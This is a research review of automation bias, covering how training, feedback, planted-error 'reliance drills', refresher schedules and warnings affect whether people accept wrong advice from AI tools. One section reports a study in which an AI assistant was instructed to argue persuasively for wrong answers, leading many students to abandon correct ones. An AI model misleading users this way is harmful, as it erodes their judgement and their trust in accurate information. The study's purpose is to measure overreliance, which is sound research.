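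This makes sense, because the tool's diagnoses had always been correct during practice. The students had learned only that its *alarms* could fail. Bahner and colleagues consider such specific learning desirable in principle, since a person who stops trusting the tool entirely after one failure will reject a lot of good advice. But practice protects people only against the kinds of failure that the trainers thought to include.

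The laboratory had found the opposite pattern in an earlier companion experiment, also with 24 participants. Students who received false diagnoses from the tool during practice later verified its diagnoses more thoroughly than students who had only been told it could fail, but they did not look at the system more often while the tool was silent. The result for how often they looked came from an exploratory analysis, so it is weaker evidence on its own, but it fits the later experiment well.

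Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012) report in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* that 21% of participants in the companion experiment followed a wrong diagnosis in the test. Practice with false diagnoses can't explain the whole gap between 21% and 74%, because some participants in the companion experiment had no such practice either. Something else about the two experiments must also have differed.

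These results imply that radiologists need two separate exercises for a mammography tool that marks suspicious areas and also suggests a category. Practising on cancers that the tool failed to mark may teach them to search the unmarked parts of the image. They would still need to practise on some cases where the tool suggested the wrong category to learn to question its suggestions.

### First and second failures

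Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey studied a longer period in *Misuse of automation* (2010). Their 88 engineering students used a similar simulation, and the researchers again told everyone to cross-check every diagnosis. At the end of the session, the tool gave a wrong diagnosis after either five or 20 correct ones. Half of the students had also seen a wrong diagnosis at the start. The table shows how many students followed the final, wrong diagnosis.

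| | After 5 correct diagnoses | After 20 correct diagnoses |
|---|---|---|
| It was the tool's first failure | 6 of 22 | 3 of 22 |
| It was the tool's second failure | 0 of 22 | 2 of 22 |

Overall, 20.4% of students followed the tool's first wrong diagnosis and 4.5% followed its second. The difference is probably real, but it rests on 11 errors, and almost all of it comes from the students who worked with the tool for only half an hour. Among those who worked for two hours and saw 20 correct diagnoses, the early failure changed the number who followed a wrong diagnosis by one.

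The results for the students' checking were more encouraging. Over the two hours, those who had met an early failure looked at 97.4% of the information needed to verify the correct diagnoses, compared with 92.0% for the others, and the gap did not shrink. Their trust in the tool also fell sharply after the failure and never reached the other group's level. An early failure therefore seems to make people check more carefully for at least two hours, but the experiment does not establish that it prevents errors for that long.

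A much smaller share of students followed a wrong diagnosis here (11 of 88) than in the experiment with missed alarms (17 of 23). One possible reason is that Reichenbach and colleagues admitted only students who had passed a test on finding faults by hand. People who can diagnose a fault themselves can check the tool's answer with less effort and have more reason to trust their own. The experiments also differed in other ways, so this explanation is a guess.

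More checking also can't prevent every commission error. In the missed-alarm experiment, about a fifth of the students who followed the wrong diagnosis had looked at all the evidence against it. In the later experiment, five of the 11 had. Reichenbach and colleagues questioned these five immediately afterwards. Four seemed to have opened the right displays with little or no awareness of what the readings meant. The fifth had apparently understood that the readings contradicted the diagnosis but followed the tool anyway.

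Experiencing a tool's failure during training can make people look at the evidence. To help those four students, trainers would have had to make them *use* it, perhaps by requiring them to state what each reading implied before accepting a diagnosis. The Berlin experiments did not test such a requirement.

Manzey also co-wrote *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, the review that concluded training can't prevent automation bias. His experiments show that the right practice can reduce it considerably, though a few of the students who had already experienced a failure still made errors.

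### Failures teach only people who find out about them

In the simulated spacecraft, an unnoticed fault eventually pushed the oxygen or pressure out of range, which the student could see. Reviewers at work often get no such signal when they miss an error.

*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* tests how much this matters. Jones and colleagues asked students 30 questions about physics, logic, probability and general facts, each with two possible answers. An AI assistant then advised each student on five of the questions. The instructions warned students that the assistant might not always be correct and asked them to think critically. The researchers had told the assistant which answer to argue for, so that it was right in all of the first four conversations with some students and wrong in all four with others. Only some students were told the correct answer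 after each conversation.

The third experiment had 420 students, about half of whom talked with the assistant. In the fifth conversation, the assistant argued against an answer the student had got right and felt about 95% sure of. The table shows how many students gave up that correct answer.

| Assistant's record in the first four conversations | Students who learned the correct answers | Students who did not |
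|---|---|---|
| Always right | 67% | 38% |
| Always wrong | 21% | 48% |

Without feedback, a consistently wrong assistant persuaded 48% of students to abandon an answer they had been nearly certain of. It was not clearly less persuasive than the assistant that had always been right, since the ten-point difference between them could be chance. These students didn't know that the assistant had already been wrong four times, and a general warning did not make up for that. With feedback, the wrong assistant persuaded only 21%.

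Feedback also made students more likely to give up a correct answer. Of those who had seen proof that the assistant was right four times, 67% did so, compared with 38% of those who had received the same good advice without proof. The first group had learned how good the assistant's record was, but they could not tell from that whether it was right this time. Their trust was reasonable on the evidence they had, but it still led to these commission errors.

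The assistant also kept some influence over students who had seen it fail. In an earlier experiment by Jones and colleagues, the last question was one the student had felt unsure about. The assistant had by then made four proven errors in a row, but 61% of students still changed their answers on its advice. The researchers estimated that about 40% would have switched by chance alone, given how unsure they were.

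Real tools are rarely wrong five times out of five, and their developers don't usually instruct them to mislead. If a tool errs on one case in ten, people would presumably need many more cases to learn from its failures. The form of the advice also matters. Only 17% of students switched when the assistant displayed an answer without discussing it, compared with 42% after a conversation. Radiologists may find a wrong suggestion easier to resist if the tool shows only a category than if they can ask for a justification.

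### Seeing mistakes without knowing what to do about them

Even prompt, clear feedback on a tool's failures may not be enough. In *To Err Is AI!* (He, Bharos and Gadiraju, 2024), 234 people online tried to spot fake hotel reviews with advice from an AI system that was right on eight of every ten. Between two batches of ten reviews, 177 of them did a "debugging" exercise on eight more, four of which the AI got wrong. The AI highlighted the words that had influenced its verdict, and participants corrected the highlights and said whether the verdict was right. They then learned whether the verdict was right and which highlights they should have changed. The other 57 people judged the same eight reviews without any feedback.

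After the exercise, participants' accuracy fell from 67% to 63%. When they had first chosen the wrong answer and the AI gave the right one, they switched to it 30% of the time, down from 38%. When they had first chosen the right answer and the AI gave a wrong one, they kept theirs 61% of the time, down from 64%. The researchers found no significant difference in these changes between groups, including the people who did no debugging. The session took 51 minutes on average, and tiredness may have lowered everyone's scores. The results are therefore better read as a lack of benefit than as evidence of harm.

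The exercise may have given participants a misleading impression of the AI. Before it began, they guessed that the AI was right on about six reviews in ten, when the true figure was eight. An exercise in which the AI was wrong half the time was unlikely to correct that underestimate. Trainers need to include many failures if people are to learn from them in a short session, but people may then mistake the session's error rate for the tool's real one. Stating the real rate at the end would take little time.

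Another difference from the Berlin experiments probably matters more. Students in those experiments could use the spacecraft's displays to check whether the tool was right, much like the gauges in Skitka's cockpit. Someone who distrusts a tool's verdict on a hotel review can only reread the review. Experiencing a tool's failures gives people a reason to check it, but that helps only if they have something to check it against and know how to read it.

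### When doctors see the outcomes

Doctors at work see whether their patients recover. Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026), in *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, tested whether this feedback could reveal that an AI system was wrong. They asked 105 doctors to imagine treating a rare disease with a drug not yet proven to work. An AI system had labelled 30 fictitious patients as highly sensitive to the drug and 30 as having low sensitivity. For each patient, the doctor decided whether to give the drug and immediately saw whether the patient recovered.

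The labels had no bearing on how well the drug worked. In both groups, 70% of patients recovered with the drug and 20% without it, so its true effectiveness was 50 on the study's scale from 0 to 100. The doctors rated it at 69.5 for patients labelled highly sensitive and 51 for the others. In a second experiment, with 118 doctors, 70% of patients recovered whether or not they received the drug, so its true effectiveness was 0. The doctors still rated it at 67.6 for patients labelled highly sensitive and 47.2 for the others.

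The doctors' own decisions help explain why they did not learn from the evidence. In the first experiment, they gave the drug to 89% of the patients labelled highly sensitive and 56% of the others. Since the drug worked, about 65% of the first group and 48% of the second would have recovered. A doctor who compared only these recovery rates would have concluded that the AI was right, although she had created the difference by treating the first group more often.

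To judge the drug properly, she had to compare treated and untreated patients under each label. But she treated 89% of the patients labelled highly sensitive, so she would have seen only about three untreated ones, too few to judge reliably how often such patients recover without the drug.

Doctors in the second experiment had a better chance to notice that the drug was useless, because they left about six or seven of the highly sensitive patients untreated and most of those recovered. They still rated the drug as fairly effective. A likely reason is that people notice patients who take a drug and get better, and the doctors saw many of them. At the average rates, a doctor would have seen about 16 such patients labelled highly sensitive and about eight labelled as having low sensitivity.

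Vinas and colleagues are cautious about generalising from their results. The disease was invented, so the doctors could not draw on their medical knowledge, and nobody had told them whether the AI system was validated or experimental. Deferring to it at first was arguably sensible. The study also had no group without labels, so part of the belief in the useless drug may have had nothing to do with AI. The same team had earlier found a similar pattern in members of the public.

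In an interview for Digital Health Insights' *Research suggests that doctors trust AI over evidence* (2026), Vinas pointed out that training in critical thinking has reduced this kind of mistaken belief about causes. The experiments did not test such training. An organisation could also record each label, treatment and outcome, then compile a simple table of recovery rates to show what a busy doctor can't easily work out from memory. The table would need to include enough untreated patients, and outside an experiment those patients may differ in other ways from the ones doctors choose to treat.

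The doctors' situation is closer to ordinary work than that of the students in the experiments by Jones and colleagues. The students learned the correct answer to the exact question the assistant had advised them on, while the doctors learned only what happened to each patient and had to infer from many patients whether the tool was right. A hospital that relies on its staff to learn from experience should check which kind of feedback they get.

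### Why a better tool gives fewer lessons

A radiologist who reads 50 mammograms a day with a tool that is wrong on one in ten encounters five failures a day. If a new version is wrong on one in 1,000, she encounters about one a month. She may not recognise even that one, because a wrong suggestion that she accepts looks the same to her as a right one. Without outside feedback, she learns mainly from the mistakes she catches, though she most needs to learn from the ones she misses.

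Reichenbach and colleagues describe how complacency could grow. Each time the tool is right, people trust it a little more and check a little less. If they skip a check and nothing goes wrong, they have saved effort, which encourages them to skip it again. A failure interrupts this process, but accurate tools seldom fail.

Their own results support only part of this account. Trust rose at first as the tool kept giving correct diagnoses. But the students did not check less over time, and 20 correct diagnoses led to no more commission errors than five did. Two hours in a laboratory may be too short for a habit of checking less to form. The students who followed the AI assistant's wrong advice after seeing proof of its good record are better evidence that a tool's success can make people less careful.

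None of this is a reason to prefer a worse tool. Suppose a tool is wrong on ten cases in 100 and reviewers accept four of the ten wrong outputs. If a better version is wrong on only one case in 100, reviewers could accept nine in ten of its wrong outputs and still make fewer errors, 0.9 per 100 cases instead of four. Patients would be better off, even though reviewers would catch only a tenth of the tool's mistakes instead of six tenths. But an organisation that relies on human review as a safeguard would have lost most of that protection without seeing any rise in errors.

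The remaining failures may also be harder to deal with. Bainbridge (1983) argued that when an operator has to take over from an automated process, something has probably already gone wrong with it, so the operator needs more skill than usual and a lighter workload. A reviewer who has rarely had to disagree with the tool has had little chance to prepare for taking over when it fails.

### Planting errors in live work

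If a tool rarely fails, an organisation can introduce failures deliberately. Schwaninger and Wales trace the basic principle to a 1964 discussion of radar operators and industrial inspectors in *One year later*, their study of airport screeners, who also watch for things that seldom appear.

Airports routinely use the method, under the name threat image projection. As *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* (Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2025) explains, the software inserts a stored X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb into the images of 1–4% of passengers' bags. A screener who suspects a threat presses a button and learns at once whether it was a test. If it was, the software removes the false item and the screener inspects the bag again, so that the test can't hide a real weapon. The system records how many test items each screener finds.

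The tests address two problems of rare failures. People are more likely to miss things that seldom occur, and the tests make threats more common. Screeners also get feedback from the tests, which they almost never get from real threats. In the European Union, a screener who finds too few test items must take further training.

Buser and colleagues analysed about 1.2 million such tests at one European airport. Screeners who found more of the projected items also did better in covert tests, in which people tried to carry real prohibited items through security. The projected images are therefore a valid measure of how well screeners detect threats. The study did not compare screeners who worked with the tests to screeners who worked without them, so it doesn't show how much the tests improve detection.

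The machines in the airport study had no automatic detection of explosives, so the tests measured whether screeners found threats themselves, not how they reviewed a tool's advice. To test reliance on a mammography tool, a hospital would instead have to plant wrong suggestions or remove correct markings.

Hunter, Moulange and colleagues propose drills for AI systems in general in *Monitoring Human Dependence On AI Systems With Reliance Drills*. An organisation secretly alters an AI system's output to include a mistake that a competent person should catch. Reviewers who reject the output pass. Those who accept it get an immediate explanation, and repeated failures could lead to a training course. The paper compares the drills to the fake scam emails that companies send to their own staff.

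One of its examples is an AI system that drafts doctors' replies to patients. One draft in 1,000 would contain a small but important medical error. If the doctor tried to send it, the software would stop the message and point out the mistake.

Such drills have several costs:

- **Harm from the test itself.** If the safeguard fails, a patient receives false advice that the hospital wrote on purpose. Hunter and colleagues would suspend drills during emergencies and would never run them live in nuclear command, where only a separate training environment is safe enough.
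- **Extra work.** Reviewers have to redo each altered case with the genuine output.
- **Anxiety and evasion.** Staff who know that a test may come at any time may find work more stressful, and some may switch to outside AI tools that don't test them.
- **Overcorrection.** Planted errors make the tool seem less accurate than it is. If the tool is wrong on 1% of cases and the hospital plants errors in another 2%, reviewers see three times the real error rate and may start to reject good advice.

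Reviewers may also learn to recognise the tests instead of the mistakes. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (2022), 51 professional screeners rated 600 projected images and judged that 34% had visible flaws or showed an implausible scene, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse where no attacker would hide it. A screener who gets good at noticing odd-looking images could score well on the tests and still miss a real weapon. Careful design can reduce the problem, since items projected into bags looked much more realistic than those projected onto loose objects in a tray. Errors planted in an AI system's output should likewise resemble the mistakes that the tool really makes.

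An organisation needs many tests of each person to judge any one of them reliably. Buser and colleagues found that it takes about 100 tests per screener to reach a reliability of 0.7, meaning that 70% of the variation in scores reflects real differences between people and the rest is chance. They recommend a reliability of at least 0.8, and ideally more than 0.9, before a score has consequences for someone's job. Reaching 0.9 would take nearly 400 tests, by the standard formula they applied.

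Busy airport screeners can reach such numbers, but a doctor who sends 50 AI-drafted emails a day, with an error planted in one of every 1,000, would face about one drill a month. She would need more than eight years to complete 100. The drills might still remind her to check, and could show a hospital how its doctors do as a group, but they would be a poor way to judge her individually.

Hunter and colleagues outline a trial of their proposal with about 150 or more medical students, but they do not report running it. One group would answer difficult questions alone, another would have AI advice, and a third would have the same advice but also meet one or two planted errors early on, with feedback. Comparing the two groups with advice would show whether the drill reduced overreliance and whether it lowered students' overall scores by making them too suspicious. An optional fourth group would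 meet the same planted errors without being told they were errors, which would show how much of any benefit depends on the feedback.

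## Do annual refreshers preserve what training achieved?

In the Berlin experiments, students worked with the tool for about two hours, but a radiologist may use one tool for years. To test directly whether yearly refreshers preserve the effect of the first training, researchers would have to train reviewers, wait weeks or months, and then count how many wrong outputs they accept.

No study seems to have tested whether annual refreshers preserve what training achieved. Two searches of the preprint server arXiv (from 2025), one of the medical database PubMed (from 2024) and one of the web found none, though they were not exhaustive. A few studies come close. In *Tailored to you* (2026), 992 people used a language model in five daily sessions, but the researchers measured over-reliance only once, at the end, and did not train anyone to avoid it. *Effect of AI-driven simulation integrated with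 virtual case-based training* describes a retest of 100 junior eye doctors a month after their training. The retest measured how consistently they diagnosed and how well they managed patients, not how they responded to wrong advice.

*Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (2025) followed people for four weeks as they judged news items with a chatbot's help. They became less accurate at judging new items without the chatbot. If radiologists' reading skills declined in the same way, a refresher about the tool would not restore those skills.

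The best available evidence therefore comes from other kinds of training, and can only suggest what might happen with AI tools.

### Yearly security training at a hospital system

In *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice*, Ho, Mirian and colleagues (2025) studied 19,789 employees of UC San Diego Health. Phishing emails trick people into clicking a harmful link or giving away a password. Every employee had to take a yearly online course, largely about such tricks. Course dates were spread over the year because employees had joined at different times. About once a month, for eight months, the organisation sent each employee a fake phishing email and recorded who clicked.

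The odds of clicking hardly changed with time since the course. They were multiplied by 0.998 for every additional 30 days (95% confidence interval 0.996 to 1.000), a fall of about 2% over a year. If the course had worked and its effect had faded, the odds should have been lowest just after the course and then risen.

Repeating the annual course made no visible difference. Employees in their first month after it clicked on phishing links about as often as those who were overdue for the next one. The course may never have helped, or it may have helped for longer than a year. Ho and colleagues lean towards the first explanation, because in earlier research people's gains on security quizzes disappeared within months. They could not test it because the course was mandatory, which left no untrained group for comparison. The course dates were also not assigned at random.

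The organisation also tested training given at the moment of failure, which resembles the reliance drills that Hunter and colleagues propose. It randomly assigned employees to five groups. In four groups, anyone who clicked immediately saw a page of advice or an interactive exercise. In the fifth, they saw only an error message. Across all the emails, employees in the training groups clicked 1.7 percentage points less often than those in the fifth group. The choice of email mattered far more. Only 1.8% of recipients fell for the least convincing email, while 30.8% fell for the most convincing.

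The 1.7-point figure understates the training's effect on those who received it, because the groups included many people who had not yet clicked on anything and so had seen no training. But those who saw it paid little attention. More than half of the training sessions ended within ten seconds, and employees completed only 24% of them.

Employees who had completed an interactive exercise had 19% lower odds of later clicking than those who had received one but not finished it. Completing a static page of advice brought no such benefit, which Ho and colleagues take as some evidence that the exercise itself helped. But the employees who finished an exercise may already have been more diligent, since finishing required answering every question rather than just clicking a button at the bottom of a page.

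Refreshers could be more or less useful for reviewing AI output than for handling email. Judging the tool's suggestion is part of the radiologist's job, whereas security distracts most employees from theirs. But a radiologist who rejects a correct suggestion may miss a cancer, while an employee who ignores a doubtful email often loses little. The study counted only clicks, so it can't show whether the training also made people ignore genuine emails.

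### A gain that lasted about four months

A smaller study of phishing training did find forgetting. *An investigation of phishing awareness and education over time* (Reinheimer, Aldag and colleagues, 2020) studied staff at a German state surveying office who had to attend a tutorial of three to four hours, part of it on phishing. Volunteers then sorted 20 pictures of emails, half of them phishing. The researchers tested different employees at each interval so that nobody improved by taking the test again. They scored the answers by d′ (sensitivity), which doesn't rise if people only become more suspicious of every email.

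Employees tested right after the tutorial or four months later did significantly better than those tested before it, but those tested after six months did not. Most groups had only about 35 people, so some benefit may have remained undetected. At six months, the researchers gave other employees one of four short refreshers. An eight-minute video and a set of interactive examples worked best, and people who received either still did better than the untrained group six months later.

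These employees knew their task was to spot phishing, while the hospital employees were busy with something else. People may therefore keep a skill for months and still not use it at work. Skitka's students also knew the aid could be wrong, but many probably didn't look at the gauge. A refresher that restores the skill would not solve that problem.

### Training against biases in judgement

In *Debiasing Decisions*, Morewedge, Yoon and colleagues (2015) ran two experiments in which they trained people once and tested them again two or three months later. The training covered general biases, such as looking mainly for evidence that supports what one already believes, with three in the first experiment and three others in the second. Some participants watched a 30-minute video that explained the three biases and how to counter them. Others played a computer game for about an hour, in which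 they made decisions, learned how biased those decisions were, and practised. Across both experiments, 481 people completed the training and 388 completed the later test.

| Reduction in bias | Right after training | At follow-up |
|---|---|---|
| Game, first experiment (8 weeks) | 46% | 35% |
| Video, first experiment (8 weeks) | 19% | 20% |
| Game, second experiment (12 weeks) | 32% | 24% |
| Video, second experiment (12 weeks) | 26% | 19% |

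In both experiments, the players kept about three quarters of their initial improvement. The game was more effective than the video at follow-up, though in the second experiment the difference could be due to chance. The game also took twice as long, so the extra time may have contributed to its advantage, as well as the practice and feedback.

Participants' *knowledge* of the biases followed a different pattern. On a 100-point test of recognising them, viewers of the first video improved from 35 to 69 and players of the first game from 36 to 59. Eight weeks later, the viewers scored 51 and the players 48. The video was better at teaching people to recognise biases, although the game made them less biased. An organisation that ends its refresher with a quiz could easily choose the wrong format, or conclude from falling scores that its reviewers' decisions had got worse.

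Everyone in these experiments received some training, so part of the improvement could have come from taking a similar test twice. A later field test of the first game included an untrained group. *Retention and Transfer of Cognitive Bias Mitigation Interventions*, a systematic review, reports that trained participants were 19% less likely to choose the inferior solution to a business case, up to 52 days after playing. The participants did not know the case was a test of their training. The review cautions that they may have learned one specific trick, looking for evidence against a hypothesis.

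That trick would be useful to a radiologist who sees a tool's suggested category. But the participants worked on written problems without a tool, and nothing in their daily lives discouraged them from looking for contrary evidence. A radiologist whose tool is nearly always right has daily experience that discourages looking, so her training could wear off faster.

### How fast unused skills fade

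Research on skill decay, the loss of a skill during a period without practice, covers much longer gaps. Arthur and colleagues (1998) produced the best-known meta-analysis, a statistical pooling of many studies. According to Tatel's *A Meta-Analytic Investigation of Procedural Skill Retention and Decay* (2023), they found almost no loss within a day of training and a loss of about 1.3 to 1.4 standard deviations after more than a year. After a loss of that size, the average person performs about as well as someone in the bottom tenth did right after training.

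An employer can't use these figures to decide when to schedule a refresher. About half of the 178 results came from gaps of a week or less, and only three from gaps of more than a year. The losses also did not grow steadily, averaging 1.0 standard deviation after one to seven days, 0.65 after one to three months, and 1.0 again after six months to a year. People don't recover skills by leaving them unused, so differences in the tasks between groups of studies must explain much of this pattern.

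*Procedural skill retention and decay* (2025) pools 1,344 results from 457 reports. It estimates that people who stop using a skill lose half of their gain in accuracy after about 6.5 months and half of their gain in speed after about 13 months. If reviewers lost the benefit of training at the same rate as accuracy, most of it would be gone by the time of a yearly refresher.

However, this meta-analysis covers only skills with a physical component, such as inserting a breathing tube, whereas reviewers mostly need judgement. Reviewers also use their tool every day but rarely practise catching its mistakes. A radiologist could therefore get faster and more confident with the tool while becoming worse at noticing when it is wrong.

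### Why once a year?

None of this research supports 12 months as the interval between refreshers. In Reinheimer and colleagues' study, the benefit was no longer measurable after six months. Participants in Morewedge and colleagues' study still had most of the benefit at three months, when testing ended. *From Diagnosis to Inoculation* (2026), a paper on teaching people to resist misleading AI output, cites research in which the effect of training against misinformation weakened after about 13 days. How quickly people forget evidently depends on what they learned, how they learned it and how researchers tested them.

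The yearly interval is set for administrative reasons. At UC San Diego Health, the personnel system automatically reassigned the security course 365 days after an employee completed it, as part of a programme meant to satisfy internal policy and outside regulators. At the German office, the next training was required after a year "due to compliance reasons". A yearly rule is easy to run, and an inspector can audit it with only a list of completion dates. Canada's directive likewise requires proof that officials completed their recurring courses.

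An organisation can keep a yearly course to satisfy its auditors and still run training at a different interval to help staff learn. After seeing the results, the German office decided to send all its staff the video and interactive examples every six months.

### When the tool changes between sessions

Phishing courses also go out of date as attackers change their methods, but a reviewer's own employer or supplier can change an AI tool overnight. For example, *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence* reports that future versions of an autism-diagnosis aid will show how certain the model is, and that the developers aim to match this certainty to the model's actual reliability. A clinician who had learned to ignore how confident the first version sounded would have to unlearn that habit.

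Suppose a mammography tool is right on 60% of images of dense breast tissue, and a radiologist reading alone is right on 75%. Her training teaches her to go by her own reading on these images, which saves 15 errors per 100 compared with following the tool. An update then raises the tool's accuracy on these images to 85%. If she still follows her training, she makes ten more errors per 100 than the tool would, so remembering it better now does more harm. The update may also have introduced a weakness elsewhere that nobody has told her about.

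A yearly refresher could leave a reviewer using an outdated rule about the tool's errors for up to 12 months. It would make more sense to tie training on these rules to new versions of the tool. Before each update, the organisation would run the new version on old cases with known answers, compare its errors with those of the previous version, and tell reviewers which rules to drop or add. General habits, such as forming one's own view of the image first, don't depend on the version and could follow a separate schedule.

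### A trial that could settle the interval

An organisation with several hundred reviewers, such as a national screening programme or a welfare agency, could measure how much they forget over time. It would train new users of a tool and randomly assign them to take their first refresher after three, six, nine or 12 months. A fifth group would learn to operate the tool at the start but take the interpretive course only after a year. Without that group, finding no difference between the refresher intervals would be as hard to interpret as the flat result at UC San Diego Health.

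Because the dates are staggered, reviewers working in the same month would have had different amounts of time since their last session. Researchers could then separate forgetting from anything that affects everyone at once, such as a software update or a busy season.

Each month, before and after the refreshers, the organisation would add hidden test cases to every reviewer's normal work. For radiologists, these could be 20 old mammograms with known outcomes, ten with a wrong suggestion and ten with a right one, among the thousand or so they read. No patient would be waiting for the result, so the software would not have to reveal the test. Revealing it would give reviewers feedback, which is itself training, and the 2025 meta-analysis warns researchers to separate what people have retained from what they relearn during testing. Some cases would be much harder than others, as some phishing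 emails were, so each case should appear equally often in every group and at every interval. The planted suggestions should also stay the same when the tool is updated.

The main result would be a decay curve, which shows how the acceptance of wrong advice changes with time since the last session. A simple form is:

acceptance after t months = b − g × 2^(−t/h)

Here b is the percentage of wrong suggestions that reviewers accept without training, g is the immediate reduction from training, and h is the number of months it takes for half of that reduction to disappear. Suppose b is 60%, g is 20 percentage points and h is six months. Reviewers would accept 40% of wrong suggestions right after training, 50% after six months and 55% after a year. If each refresher restored the full effect, yearly sessions would lower acceptance by an average of 11 points and half-yearly sessions by 14. For a radiologist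 who reads 10,000 mammograms a year with a tool that is wrong on 5% of them, a second session each year would prevent about 18 more accepted errors.

A study would need roughly 75 reviewers per group to distinguish a 50% acceptance rate for wrong suggestions from a 40% rate in a given month, if each reviewer saw ten wrong suggestions and a tenth of the variation came from differences between reviewers. It would need fewer if the researchers fitted one curve to all the months together. They would also have to plot how often reviewers accepted correct suggestions, to rule out the possibility that reviewers had only become more suspicious of the tool in general.

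If trained reviewers accepted wrong advice much less often than the untrained group all year, the organisation could safely wait longer between refreshers. If they were accepting it as often as the untrained group again within weeks, even quarterly sessions would leave them unprotected most of the time, and the money would be better spent on helping them while they work.

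## Do reminders and on-screen warnings keep reviewers careful?

A radiologist who took a course on her AI tool in January may not think of the course when she reads her fortieth mammogram on a busy day in June. An on-screen reminder appears when she needs it and costs almost nothing. But if she reads 10,000 mammograms a year, she will see the reminder with every one and may stop noticing it.

People respond less and less to something they see or hear repeatedly, such as a ticking clock. Psychologists call this habituation. Vance, Jenkins and colleagues, in *Tuning Out Security Warnings* (2018), explain it as a form of learning. The brain unconsciously compares each new sight with a stored model of what it has met before, and if the two match, the person pays little attention and responds from memory. On this account, attention should partly recover after a break, because the memory fades.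 Attention should also last longer if a warning's appearance keeps changing, because the new version doesn't match the stored one, which is the argument for rotating reminders.

### Warnings on a phone

Vance and colleagues first tested the idea with 15 people who spent about half an hour a day in a brain scanner for five consecutive days. Each day, the participants saw 40 computer-security warnings four times each, mixed with ordinary software screens, and rated how serious each warning was. Half of the warnings always looked the same, while the researchers varied the rest each time by adding a symbol, turning the background red, or making the warning jiggle or zoom.

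The average number of times participants' eyes came to rest on a warning, measured with an eye tracker, fell from 9.1 on the first day to 7.4 on the fifth. Activity in visual areas of the brain also fell with repetition. Both declined more slowly for the changing warnings. Attention partly recovered overnight, but no more for the changing warnings than for the fixed ones.

People don't normally see 160 security warnings a day, and the scanner measured their attention, not whether they obeyed the warnings. The team therefore ran a second experiment, in which 102 students installed apps on their own Android phones every weekday for three weeks. The researchers ran the app store but told the students that it was unconnected to the research team. Before each installation, the store listed the permissions the app requested. The students had instructions to refuse any app that requested permission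 to charge their credit card, delete their photos, record audio at any time or sell their browsing data, and they had passed a quiz on these four permissions. They saw about five lists a day, more than a third of which contained a forbidden permission.

For 55 students, the list always had the same design. For the other 47, its design changed each time, and the researchers brought in a new set of designs every four days.

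| Design of the warning | Risky apps refused at the start | Risky apps refused after three weeks |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 87% | 55% |
| Changing | 87% | 76% |

Varying the warnings' design prevented about two thirds of the decline. In Vance and colleagues' statistical model of all the data, the odds that a student refused a risky app fell by about 2.7% with each fixed warning and 1.2% with each changing one.

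Habituation may not be the whole explanation. No student was harmed after installing a risky app, so some may have decided that the warnings were false alarms. The researchers reply that neither group was harmed, yet the students with changing warnings stayed much more careful. That is a good reason to think the design mattered, but a belief that the warnings were false alarms could still explain part of the decline in both groups.

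### From noticing a warning to finding a mistake

A student who read the list of permissions knew at once whether to refuse the app, but a radiologist who reads that her tool can be wrong still has to find the mistake. Suppose she notices a fixed reminder 55% of the time and a rotating one 76% of the time, as the students did after three weeks. If noticing the reminder makes her look again, and she then catches 40% of the tool's mistakes but otherwise none, she would catch 22% with the fixed reminder and 30% with the rotating one, a gain of eight percentage points compared with the 21-point gain in noticing the reminder.

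Unlike most reminders, the phone warnings were also worth reading, because their content changed from app to app in both groups. A line warning that the AI can make mistakes, whatever colour the line is, gives the radiologist no information about the mammogram in front of her. New wording may hold her attention for a while, but she could soon learn that it never contains new information. The word "Verify" in Skitka's simulated cockpit was similarly uninformative, and it had no detectable effect on errors.

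The phone experiment is therefore good evidence that a fixed warning loses its effect within weeks and that varying the warning slows this loss. It does not show whether warnings about AI have any effect to begin with.

### One warning at the start

In *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, Vicente and Matute (2026) tested such warnings in three experiments, the first with students and the other two with people recruited online. Participants looked at pictures of invented tissue samples and decided whether each came from a sick patient, which depended on whether the sample had more dark or light cells.

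Vicente and Matute tested whether people would copy an AI's mistakes and keep making them once the AI was gone. Participants classified 60 samples while seeing a simulated AI's recommendations, then 25 more without them. The AI was wrong on ten of the first 60, always on samples with the same mix of cells, where one colour outnumbered the other 60 to 40.

The general warning in the second and third experiments was that AI systems are not infallible, can be biased and can make wrong recommendations. Participants read it once, before they began. The table gives the error rates on the kind of sample that the AI got wrong.

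| Experiment | What participants read about the AI | Errors with the AI | Errors afterwards, without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing about its accuracy | 29% | 19% |
| 1 | 80% of its recommendations are correct | 20% | 13% |
| 1 | 20% of its recommendations are wrong | 13% | 7% |
| 2 | No warning | about 30% | about 28% |
| 2 | General warning | 17% | about 14% |
| 3 | No warning | 35% | 24% |
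| 3 | General warning | 32% | 15% |
| 3 | General warning, but no AI at any point | 4% | 6% |

In the first experiment, people who read that the AI was wrong 20% of the time copied fewer of its mistakes than people who read nothing about its accuracy, though the difference was clear only in the second half of the assisted samples. Vicente and Matute recommend stressing the error rate, but the number of mistakes copied did not differ reliably between people who read "20% wrong" and people who read "80% correct".

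The general warning cut copied errors by 13 percentage points in the second experiment but by only three in the third, which used the same message and almost the same procedure. The three-point difference could easily be chance. In the two experiments combined, warned participants made errors on about 24% of these samples and unwarned participants on 32%. That gap is a little over twice its standard error, so the warning probably helps, but by less than the 13 points measured in the second experiment.

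Vicente and Matute also conclude from the third experiment that the warning protected people after the AI was gone. Their reason is that warned participants' error rate no longer differed clearly from that of people who had never used the AI, while unwarned participants' rate did. This is weak support, because the warned and unwarned groups did not differ clearly from each other.

In the third experiment, people did much better without the AI. On the 10 samples the AI got wrong, they made errors 4% of the time, compared with 32% for people who had both the AI and the warning. Even across all 60 samples, including the 50 the AI got right, the unassisted participants averaged about two errors and the warned participants nearly four.

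The task exaggerates this drawback. People could judge nearly every sample correctly by eye, so a tool that was wrong on one in six had little to offer them. A good mammography tool, by contrast, finds cancers that the radiologist would miss. The task also made the warning unusually easy to act on, because anyone who looked closely could see which colour was in the majority. It is discouraging that people given the warning still copied a third of the AI's mistakes in the third experiment.

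### Disclaimers attached to the advice

A disclaimer can also appear with each piece of advice. *To rely or not to rely?* compared such disclaimers with two other changes to a language model's advice. Participants answered two difficult logic questions from a law-school admission test and estimated the number of beans in two jars. They answered first alone and then with advice that the researchers had randomly made good or bad.

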